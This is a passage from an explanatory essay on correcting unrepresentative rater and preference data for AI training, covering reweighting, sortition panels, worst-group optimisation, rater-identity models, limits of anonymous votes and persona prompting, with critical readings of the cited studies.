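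Raking can still give combinations of traits the wrong weight. In this example, it gives older women 31.3% of the total weight because it preserves the association between age and gender among the raters. If older women make up 35% of the population, the raked weights underrepresent them. *balance* therefore advises against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup when a researcher knows the population's full breakdown.

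Another method uses a classifier to estimate the ratio directly. The developer trains it on equal numbers of people from the source and the target to estimate the probability p that a person came from the source. Since p = p_S/(p_S + p_T), the weight is (1 − p)/p, and someone with a 20% chance of coming from the source gets a weight of 4. This works with many characteristics at once, including continuous ones such as age in years. But the classifier should exclude characteristics that predict who signs up but are unrelated to how people answer, since they make the weights more uneven without removing any bias.

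Pollsters also use statistical models to estimate answers for cells with few respondents. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) describes multilevel regression and post-stratification, in which a model estimates the typical answer in each cell and the researcher weights these estimates by the cells' population shares. The paper cites evidence that choosing the right characteristics matters more than choosing the right model.

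### Fewer labels than it seems

Weights make an estimate less precise because they concentrate influence on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the two-group example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to 8,000 × 0.25 + 2,000 × 9 = 20,000. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000²/20,000 = 5,000, half the actual number of labels. This formula is approximate because it assumes that weights and answers are unrelated. The standard error for a share near one half rises from 0.005 to about 0.007, which is a small increase compared with the error of 0.28 that weighting removes.

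The loss looks worse when a small team does all the labelling. Among 40 contractors, eight would belong to group B and together determine 60% of the result. Each would count for 7.5%, so one careless or unusual contractor could shift the outcome noticeably.

If only 2% of the raters belonged to group B, their labels would each get a weight of 30, and 10,000 labels would have an effective sample size of about 550. Practitioners often trim such large weights. A cap of 10 would raise the effective sample size to about 1,700, but it would also move the estimate from 0.48 to 0.67, which would make answer 1 the preferred answer again.

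### Raters who are unusual for their group

Suppose that the members of group B who sign up as raters prefer answer 1 with probability 0.35, while group B's users prefer it with probability 0.2. Perhaps people who do paid work online have more in common with group A. The weights are the same as before, and they now give

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.57

Without weights, the figure would be 0.79, so reweighting has removed most of the error. But the weighted data still favor the wrong answer, because only 48% of users prefer answer 1. A developer who compares the weighted raters with the users will find the same proportions of A and B and may conclude that the problem is solved.

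Reweighting therefore needs two conditions:

- **Coverage:** every kind of person in the target population had some chance of becoming a rater.
- **No hidden selection within groups:** among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who became raters respond in the same way as those who did not.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the data. PRISM had no participants in India, so it has no Indian responses to give more weight. Hidden selection, where the participants from a group are unrepresentative of that group, is harder to notice because the group does appear in the data.

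The developer also has to know the make-up of the target population. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses post-stratification to estimate how many web pages AI has written, and it could count the pages in many of its cells exactly. But a chatbot developer may know very little about the users' age, education or religion.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States provide a rare test of weighting, because researchers could compare the answers with official counts of people who had received a first dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined three of them:

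| Survey | Typical number of responses | Some of the characteristics used for weighting | Error in mid-May 2021, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Age, sex, race, education | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, race, education, income | 4.2 |

The Household Pulse result is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to reweight raters. In a March wave, people with at most a high-school education made up 14% of the survey's respondents but 39% of American adults. The weights corrected this completely, but the survey still overestimated vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the respondents also differed from the population in their politics and in how rural their homes were, and the weights didn't adjust for either.

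They use an exact formula for the error, which in its unweighted form is

error = ρ · √((N − n)/n) · σ

Here N is the population, n is the number of responses, σ is the standard deviation of the answers and ρ is the correlation between responding to the survey and being vaccinated. With 255 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. When roughly half the population is vaccinated, σ is about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of 16 percentage points. A random sample of about ten people would typically have an error of the same size.

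Axios-Ipsos did better mainly because of how it recruited. It used a panel Ipsos built by writing to postal addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of this survey using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. A small sample doesn't guarantee quality, though, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the official figure.

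The pattern recurred in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a weighted survey with a median of 25,000 responses and 14% for a survey of about 2,700.

### Copying the labels of underrepresented raters

A developer can implement whole-number weights by copying training data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They simulated a population with equal numbers of two types of rater, one less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and one more likely. The difference from the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points.

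A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each of the two types of annotator. The researchers made a second dataset by deleting half the stricter type's labels, and a third, adjusted dataset by duplicating the three that remained. A fourth had nine labels per tweet from the lenient type and three from the strict type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset and checked how closely its predicted probabilities matched the share of people who had called each tweet offensive.

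Models trained on duplicated labels did about as well as those trained on the representative dataset, however far apart the two types were. Models trained on unbalanced data gave less accurate probabilities as the types diverged. Ordinary classification scores hardly differed between the datasets. A tweet that 80% of people find offensive keeps the same label if an unbalanced team puts the figure at 65%, so a developer who checked only whether labels were right would have missed the problem.

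Duplication did not improve the results for hate speech, which raters had marked in only about one case in six. Three copied labels contain no more information than the originals, and where nearly all the labels are "no", duplication has little to correct. But on the tweets that divided raters most evenly, duplication appeared to help with hate speech too.

This simulation met both conditions by design. Eckman and colleagues randomly deleted some of the stricter type's labels, and type was the only systematic difference between raters. With real raters, weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to compute the weights are related to the labels. Sap and colleagues found that beliefs about race predicted offensiveness ratings better than demographics did. No census records those beliefs, so a developer would have to survey the target population before weighting by them.

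### A panel drawn by lot

Like rating teams, the volunteers for citizens' assemblies are not a cross-section of the public, so organisers often draw members from them at random, subject to quotas. This procedure is called sortition. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied it to preference data from PRISM and named the method Democratic Preference Optimization.

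The target population was American adults. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each to differ from the population figure by up to a tenth of that figure. The largest panel they could form under these rules had 145 of the 1,394 available raters.

Many panels would satisfy the quotas, so the LEXIMIN algorithm assigns each panel a probability of selection. It chooses these probabilities to make the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then does the same for the second least likely, and so on. Two raters with the same recorded characteristics get the same chance. Let πᵢ be the chance that rater i is selected. These chances add up to 145, the size of the panel.

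Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. The hard scheme draws one panel and trains only on its members' judgements. The soft scheme keeps everyone's judgements and weights each rater by πᵢ. If Lᵢ is the average loss on rater i's comparisons, then

hard loss = (1/145) Σ Lᵢ over the panel's members

soft loss = (1/145) Σ πᵢLᵢ over all raters

Both schemes average within each rater first, so someone who made 100 comparisons counts no more than someone who made ten. The soft scheme also limits extreme weights automatically. No chance can exceed 1 and the average chance is 145/1,394, so no rater can count for more than about 9.6 times the average.

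For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the full pool without weights and another on PRISM's own census-matched American sample.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Soft scheme | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Hard scheme | 145 | 5,737 |
| Census-matched American sample | 230 | 9,541 |

They used DPO to train base Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no prior instruction tuning. They evaluated the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions five times, in random order.

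With 8 billion parameters, the soft model beat the full-pool model in 52.0% of comparisons (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The hard model beat the full-pool model in 61.8% (60.2% to 63.4%) and the model trained on the census-matched sample in 57.6%. The table shows how many of its four rivals each model outranked on average:

| Model size | Hard | Census-matched sample | Soft | Full pool | Untrained |
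|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.33 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| 3 billion | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| 8 billion | 2.46 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 1.93 | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at every size. Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of panels grows with model size. The soft model's lead over the full-pool model did grow, from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076, but the hard model's lead did not grow steadily. It rose from 0.486 to 0.556, then fell to 0.529.

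### Why the hard panel did better

Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing representativeness when choosing whose judgements to use works better than correcting for it afterwards, but their own proof makes this hard to accept. Rater i appears on the panel with probability πᵢ and, if selected, contributes Lᵢ/145 to the hard loss. The expected hard loss over the lottery's possible panels is therefore (1/145) Σ πᵢLᵢ, which equals the soft loss. Both schemes give every demographic group the same expected influence, so representativeness in expectation cannot explain why one model won so much more often.

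Luck is one possible explanation. The researchers drew only one panel, and its 145 members may have happened to like answers that suit the 75 principles. The narrow confidence intervals don't account for this, because they come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, all of which concern models trained on that same panel.

The models also differed in how many passes they made over their data. Each trained for 3,538 steps, or two passes over the full pool but about 20 over the hard panel's much smaller dataset. Repetition can make a model follow its training data more closely. The census-matched sample was also small, so the model trained on it made about 12 passes, and it also beat both models trained on the larger dataset.

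Sana and colleagues checked whether the smaller datasets had simply changed the models more. At 8 billion parameters, the hard model's parameters had moved about 15% further from their starting values than the full-pool model's. They retrained the hard model for 2,200 steps and the census-matched one for 2,100, which made the distances roughly equal. The ranking stayed the same, and the hard model's lead over the full-pool model shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50. This rules out distance moved as the main explanation, but 2,200 steps is about 12 passes over the panel's data, and that repetition could change what a model learns without moving its parameters further.

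Training models on several panels from the same lottery would show how much the results depend on which panel is drawn. Training others on random groups of 145 raters, with no quotas and the same number of passes over the data, would show whether the quotas matter. If the models trained on random groups did equally well, the benefit would come from using a small dataset many times.

The panel also wasn't a sample of Americans, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States and 27 were in Britain. Sana and colleagues let people from any country fill the American quotas because restricting the pool would have made a panel of this size infeasible. A married, employed Christian woman from Leeds can stand in for one from Ohio if the two judge chatbots alike, but otherwise the panel has hidden selection within groups. The model trained on the census-matched American sample still came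 second, which is surprising if resemblance to the American public made the difference.

The soft model's small lead over the full-pool model is also ambiguous. Training for the full-pool model weighted every pair of answers equally, so raters who contributed more pairs had more influence. The soft scheme removed that extra influence and applied the demographic weights at the same time, so either change could explain the lead. Training a model with equal weight for each rater and no demographic weights would separate the two effects.

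### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who doesn't know the proportions of the target population can't calculate importance weights. One alternative is to train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted DPO for this purpose. If L_g(π) is the model's average loss on group g's judgements, training looks for

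min over π of max over g of L_g(π)

The average loss for any mixture of the groups is at most the loss for the worst group, so keeping the worst group's loss low limits the average loss whatever the users' proportions are. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. The weights therefore come from the model's performance during training instead of population figures.

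Under this objective, a model that can't see whether a user belongs to group A or B predicts 0.5 for answer 1, because any higher prediction increases B's loss and any lower one increases A's. The prediction is 0.5 whether 10% or 90% of users belong to B. This is very close to the true share of 0.48 among the users in the example. But if 80% of the users belonged to A, the best prediction would be 0.76, with an average loss of 0.55, and predicting 0.5 to protect the minority would raise that loss to 0.69. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge this increase and offer a version with an adjustable balance between the worst group's loss and the average loss.

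A group's loss can also be high because its raters disagree with each other. If B's raters clicked at random, no prediction could bring their loss below 0.69, and predicting 0.5 would still minimize the objective. Group A's clear preference would then have no effect, with no benefit to anyone.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, they treated the country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other option as rejected. They used IPO, a variant of DPO, to train Google's small Gemma 2B model with and without the worst-group objective. The worst-group version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the country where it performed worst, and a smaller gap between countries. During training, the objective shifted weight to the two countries where the model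 was least accurate at the start.

The test is modest because it used only the most popular answer, which treats each country as unanimous, and because the method gave the model the group's identity in the prompt, which avoids much of the conflict between A and B. In separate simulations, weights based only on group size helped less when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, and they had no effect when the groups had equal amounts of data.

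Worst-group training can also fail the people it is meant to protect if they supplied few labels. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied a related method, MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then maximises

min over g of [ average of r_g(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

A reward model trained on only a few labels is unreliable, so the assistant pursues a poor guess at what the minority wants. In an experiment with film reviews, the minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before its scores came near the majority's.

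Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to learn a set of features from everyone's judgements and use each group's own labels only to weight those features for that group. Under their assumptions, the error bound for a group's reward then shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset rather than of the group's share of it. They compared the two methods on film reviews and on school mathematics, where the minority wanted answers that taught through guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average scores; for comparison, a model trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

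| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate reward models | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, separate reward models | Mathematics, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, the separate models did slightly better when the minority supplied 15% or 20% of the data, perhaps because the minority then had enough labels of its own. The groups were simulated from automatic scores for qualities such as brevity, and the two groups in each task had one quality in common. Real groups with less in common would probably gain less from shared features.

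## Telling the model who produced each example

Reweighting changes how much each group's data counts, but the model still learns only one average response to each prompt. A developer can instead label each example with information about who produced it, so that the model learns how different people respond. After training, the developer asks the model to respond as the people it is meant to serve would.

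In the example with groups A and B, a model given only the prompt learns that answer 1 wins 76% of judgements. A model that also sees the rater's group learns that answer 1 wins 90% of judgements in group A and 20% in group B. Averaging these rates according to each group's share of users gives 48%, the same figure as reweighting.

Labelling the examples lets the developer change the proportions later without retraining. If group B grew from 60% to 80% of users, the share for answer 1 would be 34%. The model can also give members of groups A and B different answers when a user's group is known. But the labels don't add new people, so missing groups and hidden selection within groups remain as much of a problem as with reweighting.

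### Tags for original and translated French

Machine translation is a simple case, with two kinds of producer, authors and translators. In *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019) wanted an English–French system whose output read like text by French authors. Its training data paired sentences with their translations. The original was English in some pairs and French in others, but the data didn't record which.

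The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell original French news from English news that a program had translated into French. The classifier labeled the French side of 47% of the 41 million training pairs as original. The researchers tagged those pairs and trained the translation system on all the data. To get natural French, they added the tag to new English sentences.

French speakers who compared translations of sentences originally written in English found the tagged output more fluent than an ordinary system's in 31.9% of comparisons and less fluent in 26.6%, with the rest tied. The ordinary system translated "tax free" word for word as "libre d'impôt", while the tagged output had the more usual "pas imposable" ("not taxable"). Scores for how well the translation conveyed the meaning rose from 4.51 to 4.72 on a six-point scale. The same system scored 4.67 without the tag,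 so most of that gain didn't depend on asking for original French. Separating the two kinds of text in training may have helped the system learn both.

BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 43.9 to 41.5 when the researchers used the tag. Because the references were written by translators, output that sounded less like a translation scored lower. A developer who relied on BLEU would have rejected the output that readers preferred.

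The tag did not make the system restructure sentences more freely. Riley and colleagues point out that one side of every training pair was a translation, so the system never saw original English paired with original French. This is a failure of coverage, because the tag is meant to produce a combination missing from the data.

The method also failed to improve BLEU for English–German, even on sentences whose German references were original. The German data had only about 5 million pairs, which may have been too few to split. Tags can also have the wrong effect when they track the wrong property. Riley and colleagues tried tagging French sentences by their length relative to the English, expecting translators to stay close to the source's length. On sentences with original French references, the setting meant to produce natural French scored 36.2 BLEU, lower than the 43.6 for the setting meant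 to produce translationese.

Developers can also tell the model who produced each preference label. In their worst-group method, for instance, Ramesh and colleagues put the rater's country in the prompt.

### A jury of predicted raters

A label can also identify an individual. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how each rater in a dataset would score a comment that none of them has seen. They used 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of about 17,000. When they reduced the scores to "toxic" or "not toxic", two raters of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

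The model's inputs are the comment, the rater's identity and groups the rater belongs to, such as those based on gender, race and politics. It converts each input into a list of numbers and learns how the inputs interact, much as a film service does to predict what a subscriber will like. The group inputs let it use other people's ratings when a rater has supplied only a few, and the identity input lets it learn how that rater differs from the rest of the group.

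A developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women. The program draws 12 matching raters, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median:

verdict = median over juries of [ (1/12) Σᵢ predicted score of juror i ]

Taking the median limits the effect of an unusual draw or a few bad predictions. A comment counts as toxic if the median is at least 1. If three jurors give a comment 4 and nine give it 0, the average is 1, so that jury finds it toxic although three-quarters of its members saw nothing wrong. Under a majority vote, which Gordon and colleagues use for yes-or-no labels, the comment would not count as toxic.

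On new comments, a standard classifier given only the text missed individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding the raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities as well reduced it to 0.61. Among the racial groups reported, the average error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed juries for a hypothetical platform. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments. It is unclear how much of this difference came from changing the members. The jury model also predicts average scores more accurately than the standard classifier when the raters stay the same, so the two would sometimes disagree anyway. Using the jury model to compare the moderators' juries with one that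 matched the original dataset would isolate the effect of changing the members.

Juries also depend on the dataset's coverage. The moderators sometimes asked for more jurors with a particular combination of traits than the dataset contained, and the researchers had to drop those seats, about 4% of the total.

### Experts for different raters

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, use the same three inputs but divide the work among several small networks, called experts. A component called a gate looks at the text, the rater and the rater's demographics and assigns each expert a weight. The model runs only the two or three experts with the highest weights and adds up their outputs:

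h = Σⱼ pⱼ · fⱼ(x)

Here fⱼ is an expert's output and pⱼ is its weight. A final layer turns h into one person's predicted rating. Training determines which experts handle which raters and texts. An expert does not represent a demographic group or cast a vote. To get a judgment for a whole population, a developer would still have to average the predictions for many people or assemble a jury.

On the toxicity comments that Gordon and colleagues used, this model had the lowest error for every demographic group. It also did well on offensive Reddit comments and on conversations between doctors and patients. On a chatbot safety dataset, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Xu and colleagues attribute their model's success to its structure, because it beat the Llama model on other datasets despite having fewer trained parameters.

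Their version of jury learning did poorly on the toxicity data. Only 40% of the raters in that test had also appeared in training, which may have hurt a method that relies heavily on information about individual raters.

### Identity beats demographics

Developers usually want to know what their users think, but most users have never rated anything for them, so a useful rater model would have to work for new people. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on five datasets with a total of 2,614 American raters and about 147,000 ratings. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, or from the text plus the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

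When the raters had appeared in training and only the texts were new, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the identification number made no substantial difference. When the raters were also new, both kinds of information improved the predictions negligibly, if at all, over the text alone. An identification number that was not in the training data would not be expected to help, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how groups such as older women tend to rate.

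To find out why demographics had helped with familiar raters, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with those who shared a common one. Most of the improvement was for the unique raters, so the model had apparently used their traits to identify them individually. This is easy in a small dataset. Xu and colleagues counted 177 different profiles among the 262 raters in their offensiveness data, although their profiles also included occupation.

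The improvement Gordon and colleagues found from group information may have the same cause, since they tested only on new comments, not on new raters. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. Demographics may also help more when the content is about the raters' own group.

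A rater model is still useful for comparing or combining the people in a dataset. In experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, giving the model each rater's identification number also helped it predict how ratings would be distributed on texts the raters disagreed about. But a jury seat labelled "Black woman" reflects the opinions of the particular Black women who happened to sign up, and the model has little basis for predicting anyone else's.

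The results also make privacy hard to protect. Removing names from the data does little if a model can identify a rater from age, race, gender and education. An acquaintance who knew these details could use the model to predict what that rater would think of a comment about abortion or immigration. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers might recover or link private traits such as sexual orientation, and suggest telling raters about this risk before they start. They also suggest differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. This conflicts with the purpose of a rater model, which is accurate because it learns about individuals. Grouping raters into broad categories exposes them less but makes the model much less accurate.

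### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Knowing who made each judgement matters even when the raters are a perfect sample of the users. In the earlier 60–40 example, answer 2 was better on average, but answer 1 won 53.6% of votes, the same share it could have won if every user had slightly preferred it. Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that, with at least two answers and two types of user, no method can guarantee better than chance at ranking answers by mean utility from anonymous comparisons.

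One of their proofs dilutes a population with people who don't care. Suppose that 99% of people are indifferent, while the other 1% keep the preferences in the 60–40 example but feel them 100 times as strongly. Mean utility is unchanged:

0.01 × (0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 400) = −0.4

But the votes are now almost evenly split. Indifferent people choose at random and the others almost always choose the answer they prefer, so answer 1 wins 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 50.1% of the time. If everyone's preferences were reversed, mean utility would be +0.4 and answer 1 would win 49.9% of the time.

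Making the minority smaller and its feelings stronger can bring both populations' votes arbitrarily close to coin tosses without changing either mean. No fixed number of votes is therefore enough to rank answers with a given mean utility, because a method would have to find opposite rankings in data that look the same. The proof uses implausibly strong feelings, but the 60–40 example shows that ordinary preferences can also mislead.

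Anonymous votes also hide whether a rater had a preference at all. A rater who finds two answers equally good, or can't compare them, still has to pick one if the form has only two buttons. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no statistical method can distinguish these forced choices from a real division of opinion using anonymous votes alone.

### Two judgements from the same person

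Linking just two comparisons by the same person recovers some of the missing information. In the 60–40 population, a randomly chosen person who judged the same pair twice, with no memory of the first judgement, would choose answer 1 both times with probability

0.6 × sigmoid(2)² + 0.4 × sigmoid(−4)² ≈ 0.466

In the population where everyone slightly prefers answer 1, the figure would be 0.536², or 0.287. The two populations produce identical single votes, so only the repeated votes show that one of them is divided.

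Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the win rate as the sigmoid of the mean difference in utility, m, which is accurate only when people feel much the same. Their correction adds a term for how much people differ:

win rate ≈ sigmoid(m) + (α/2) · sigmoid″(m) · V

Here sigmoid″ is the second derivative of the sigmoid, V is the variance of the utility difference across people, and α sets the strength of the correction. The estimate of V is the probability of choosing the same answer twice minus the squared win rate, with this difference divided by the square of the sigmoid's slope at m.

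For the 60–40 population, m is −0.4. Under ordinary DPO, that value corresponds to a win rate of 40.1%, so the method treats the observed rate of 53.6% as evidence that answer 1 is better. The correction at its theoretical strength, α = 1, raises the predicted win rate to 47.5%, which removes about half of the discrepancy. Setting α = 2 raises it to 54.8%, close to the observed rate. Shirali and colleagues also found that values of α above 1 worked better in a small simulation with three types of user, but they did not test this correction on a language model.

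A developer can estimate how often a person would make the same choice twice without having raters judge any pair twice, by training a model on different comparisons by the same people. This requires the model to generalise well. It also treats consistency as strength of feeling, so someone who clicks carefully will appear to care more than someone who feels the same but clicks hastily.

Some developers may already have suitable data. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked four answers supplied six comparisons, though these weren't independent. Public voting sites collect less data from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* mentions a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

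If a developer can get a judgement from every type of user on every pair of answers, there is an exact solution, which uses only the judgements on which all types agree. Suppose there are two equally common types, and that compared with answer 2, answer 1 is worth 2 points more to one type and 4 points less to the other. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when the two types agree, the odds that they both prefer answer 1 are e² × e⁻⁴ = e⁻². The exponent is the sum of their utilities, so half of it is the mean, −1. But these two types would agree only about 13% of the time, and the method discards all the other judgements. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no loss of this direct kind can find the best model and also learn from disagreements.

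They tested the exact method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on preferences from three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length texts. The resulting model ranked 71.7% of test pairs in the same order as mean utility, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To avoid wasting so much data, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type and using the average of their scores to relabel the data for DPO. That takes more computation and requires enough judgements from each type.

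### Prompting a model to play a missing group

All these methods need data from the people concerned. One shortcut is to tell a language model to answer as, for example, a Black woman, and use its responses in place of Black women's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested such prompts on 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, which rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets on five-point scales. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the five ratings with the ratings that group members had given.

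The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far probability would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match. Moving 4% of the probability one step in the wrong direction lowers the score by 0.01.

Without a profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated people. Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what people use, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged.

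The average for the instruction-tuned models hid differences between groups. Profiles brought the models' ratings closer to those of white people, men, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, but further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, although the education results don't fit that description well.

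Among single traits, accuracy fell most for Black raters, by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it fell by 0.087 on offensiveness, which is equivalent to moving about 35% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. Accuracy on politeness did not fall for any minority profile.

The next table shows how each group's average rating differed from the overall average, and how far the profile moved the models' ratings. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the model figures are for instruction-tuned models.

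| Group | Offensiveness, real difference | Offensiveness, effect of profile | Politeness, real difference | Politeness, effect of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models treated them as more easily offended. Black raters did find the comments more offensive, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. A profile could shift a model's ratings in the right direction and still make them less accurate, because a model that already rated comments as too offensive moved further from the raters when the profile raised its ratings.

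On politeness, the models rated the emails too low before seeing any profile. Most profiles raised their ratings, which improved the match whether or not the group differed from the average. A better score is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured a group's views. Larger models rated more accurately overall but gained no more from profiles. The study covers only English texts with about six ratings each, so the figures for small groups on any one text are rough.

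Xu and colleagues tried to fill gaps in their training data with prompted ratings. Their best model for this, Llama 3.3 70B, predicted individual ratings better than always guessing the dataset's average on three of five datasets, but worse on politeness and the doctor–patient conversations. Adding the artificial ratings to the training data helped with offensiveness and safety, but randomly drawn profiles helped more than profiles selected to add diverse views. The benefit may therefore have come from more data rather than better representation.

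Xu and colleagues advise never replacing the ratings of real, diverse people with artificial ones, particularly on personal subjects such as medical care. The doctor–patient ratings depended partly on people's own experience and trust in doctors, but artificial ratings based on a profile listing race and age can reflect a stereotype instead. A developer can detect that error by comparing the artificial ratings with real ones from the same group, but a missing group has no real ratings to compare.

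## Collecting data from the target population

Reweighting and labelling can't supply the views of people who are missing from the data, so a developer eventually has to ask them. Recruiting them may not be enough, because if they can only choose among answers that all share one outlook, even a perfectly representative sample of the public can't express a different one.

### When the answers are all alike

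*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by a team mostly from Meta, compares what people want from chatbots with what chatbots usually write. The pollster YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four answers to each.

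One of the four answers was Llama 3.3 70B's ordinary response, and the researchers chose the other three to express different values. Most prompts used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, diversity, protecting the environment). A secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. Each person's score on a scale was the average over the answers they picked.

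The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place the answers on the scales. People's scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. Nearly all of the models' English answers fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, and only 41% of human preference scores were at least as high on both scales as the lowest model score.

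The 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the main analysis uses few choices per person. It leaves out every case where someone picked Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%, because that answer usually gave people a second secular or self-expression option. If the prompts were divided evenly between the two scales, a typical American's score on each would rest on about three choices, and someone who picked at random among the three curated answers would land on the traditional side 37% of the time. Some of the spread among people is therefore due to chance, while the models' scores vary less because they average over many more prompts.

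Chance can't explain why the models cluster in one corner, though. In a separate test that didn't depend on people's scores, the researchers drew four answers to each prompt by running the same model repeatedly, as developers usually do to get candidate answers. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Someone who always wanted the traditional answer could express that preference on about 150 of 1,000 prompts. On the other 850, their choices would reflect length, tone or luck.

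### Asking for answers that differ

The remedy was to request all four answers at once. Instead of running the model four times, the researchers told it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the request named neither. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Given "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o normally began all four answers with "Of course!" With the new request, one answer welcomed the break and another suggested spending five minutes on the task.

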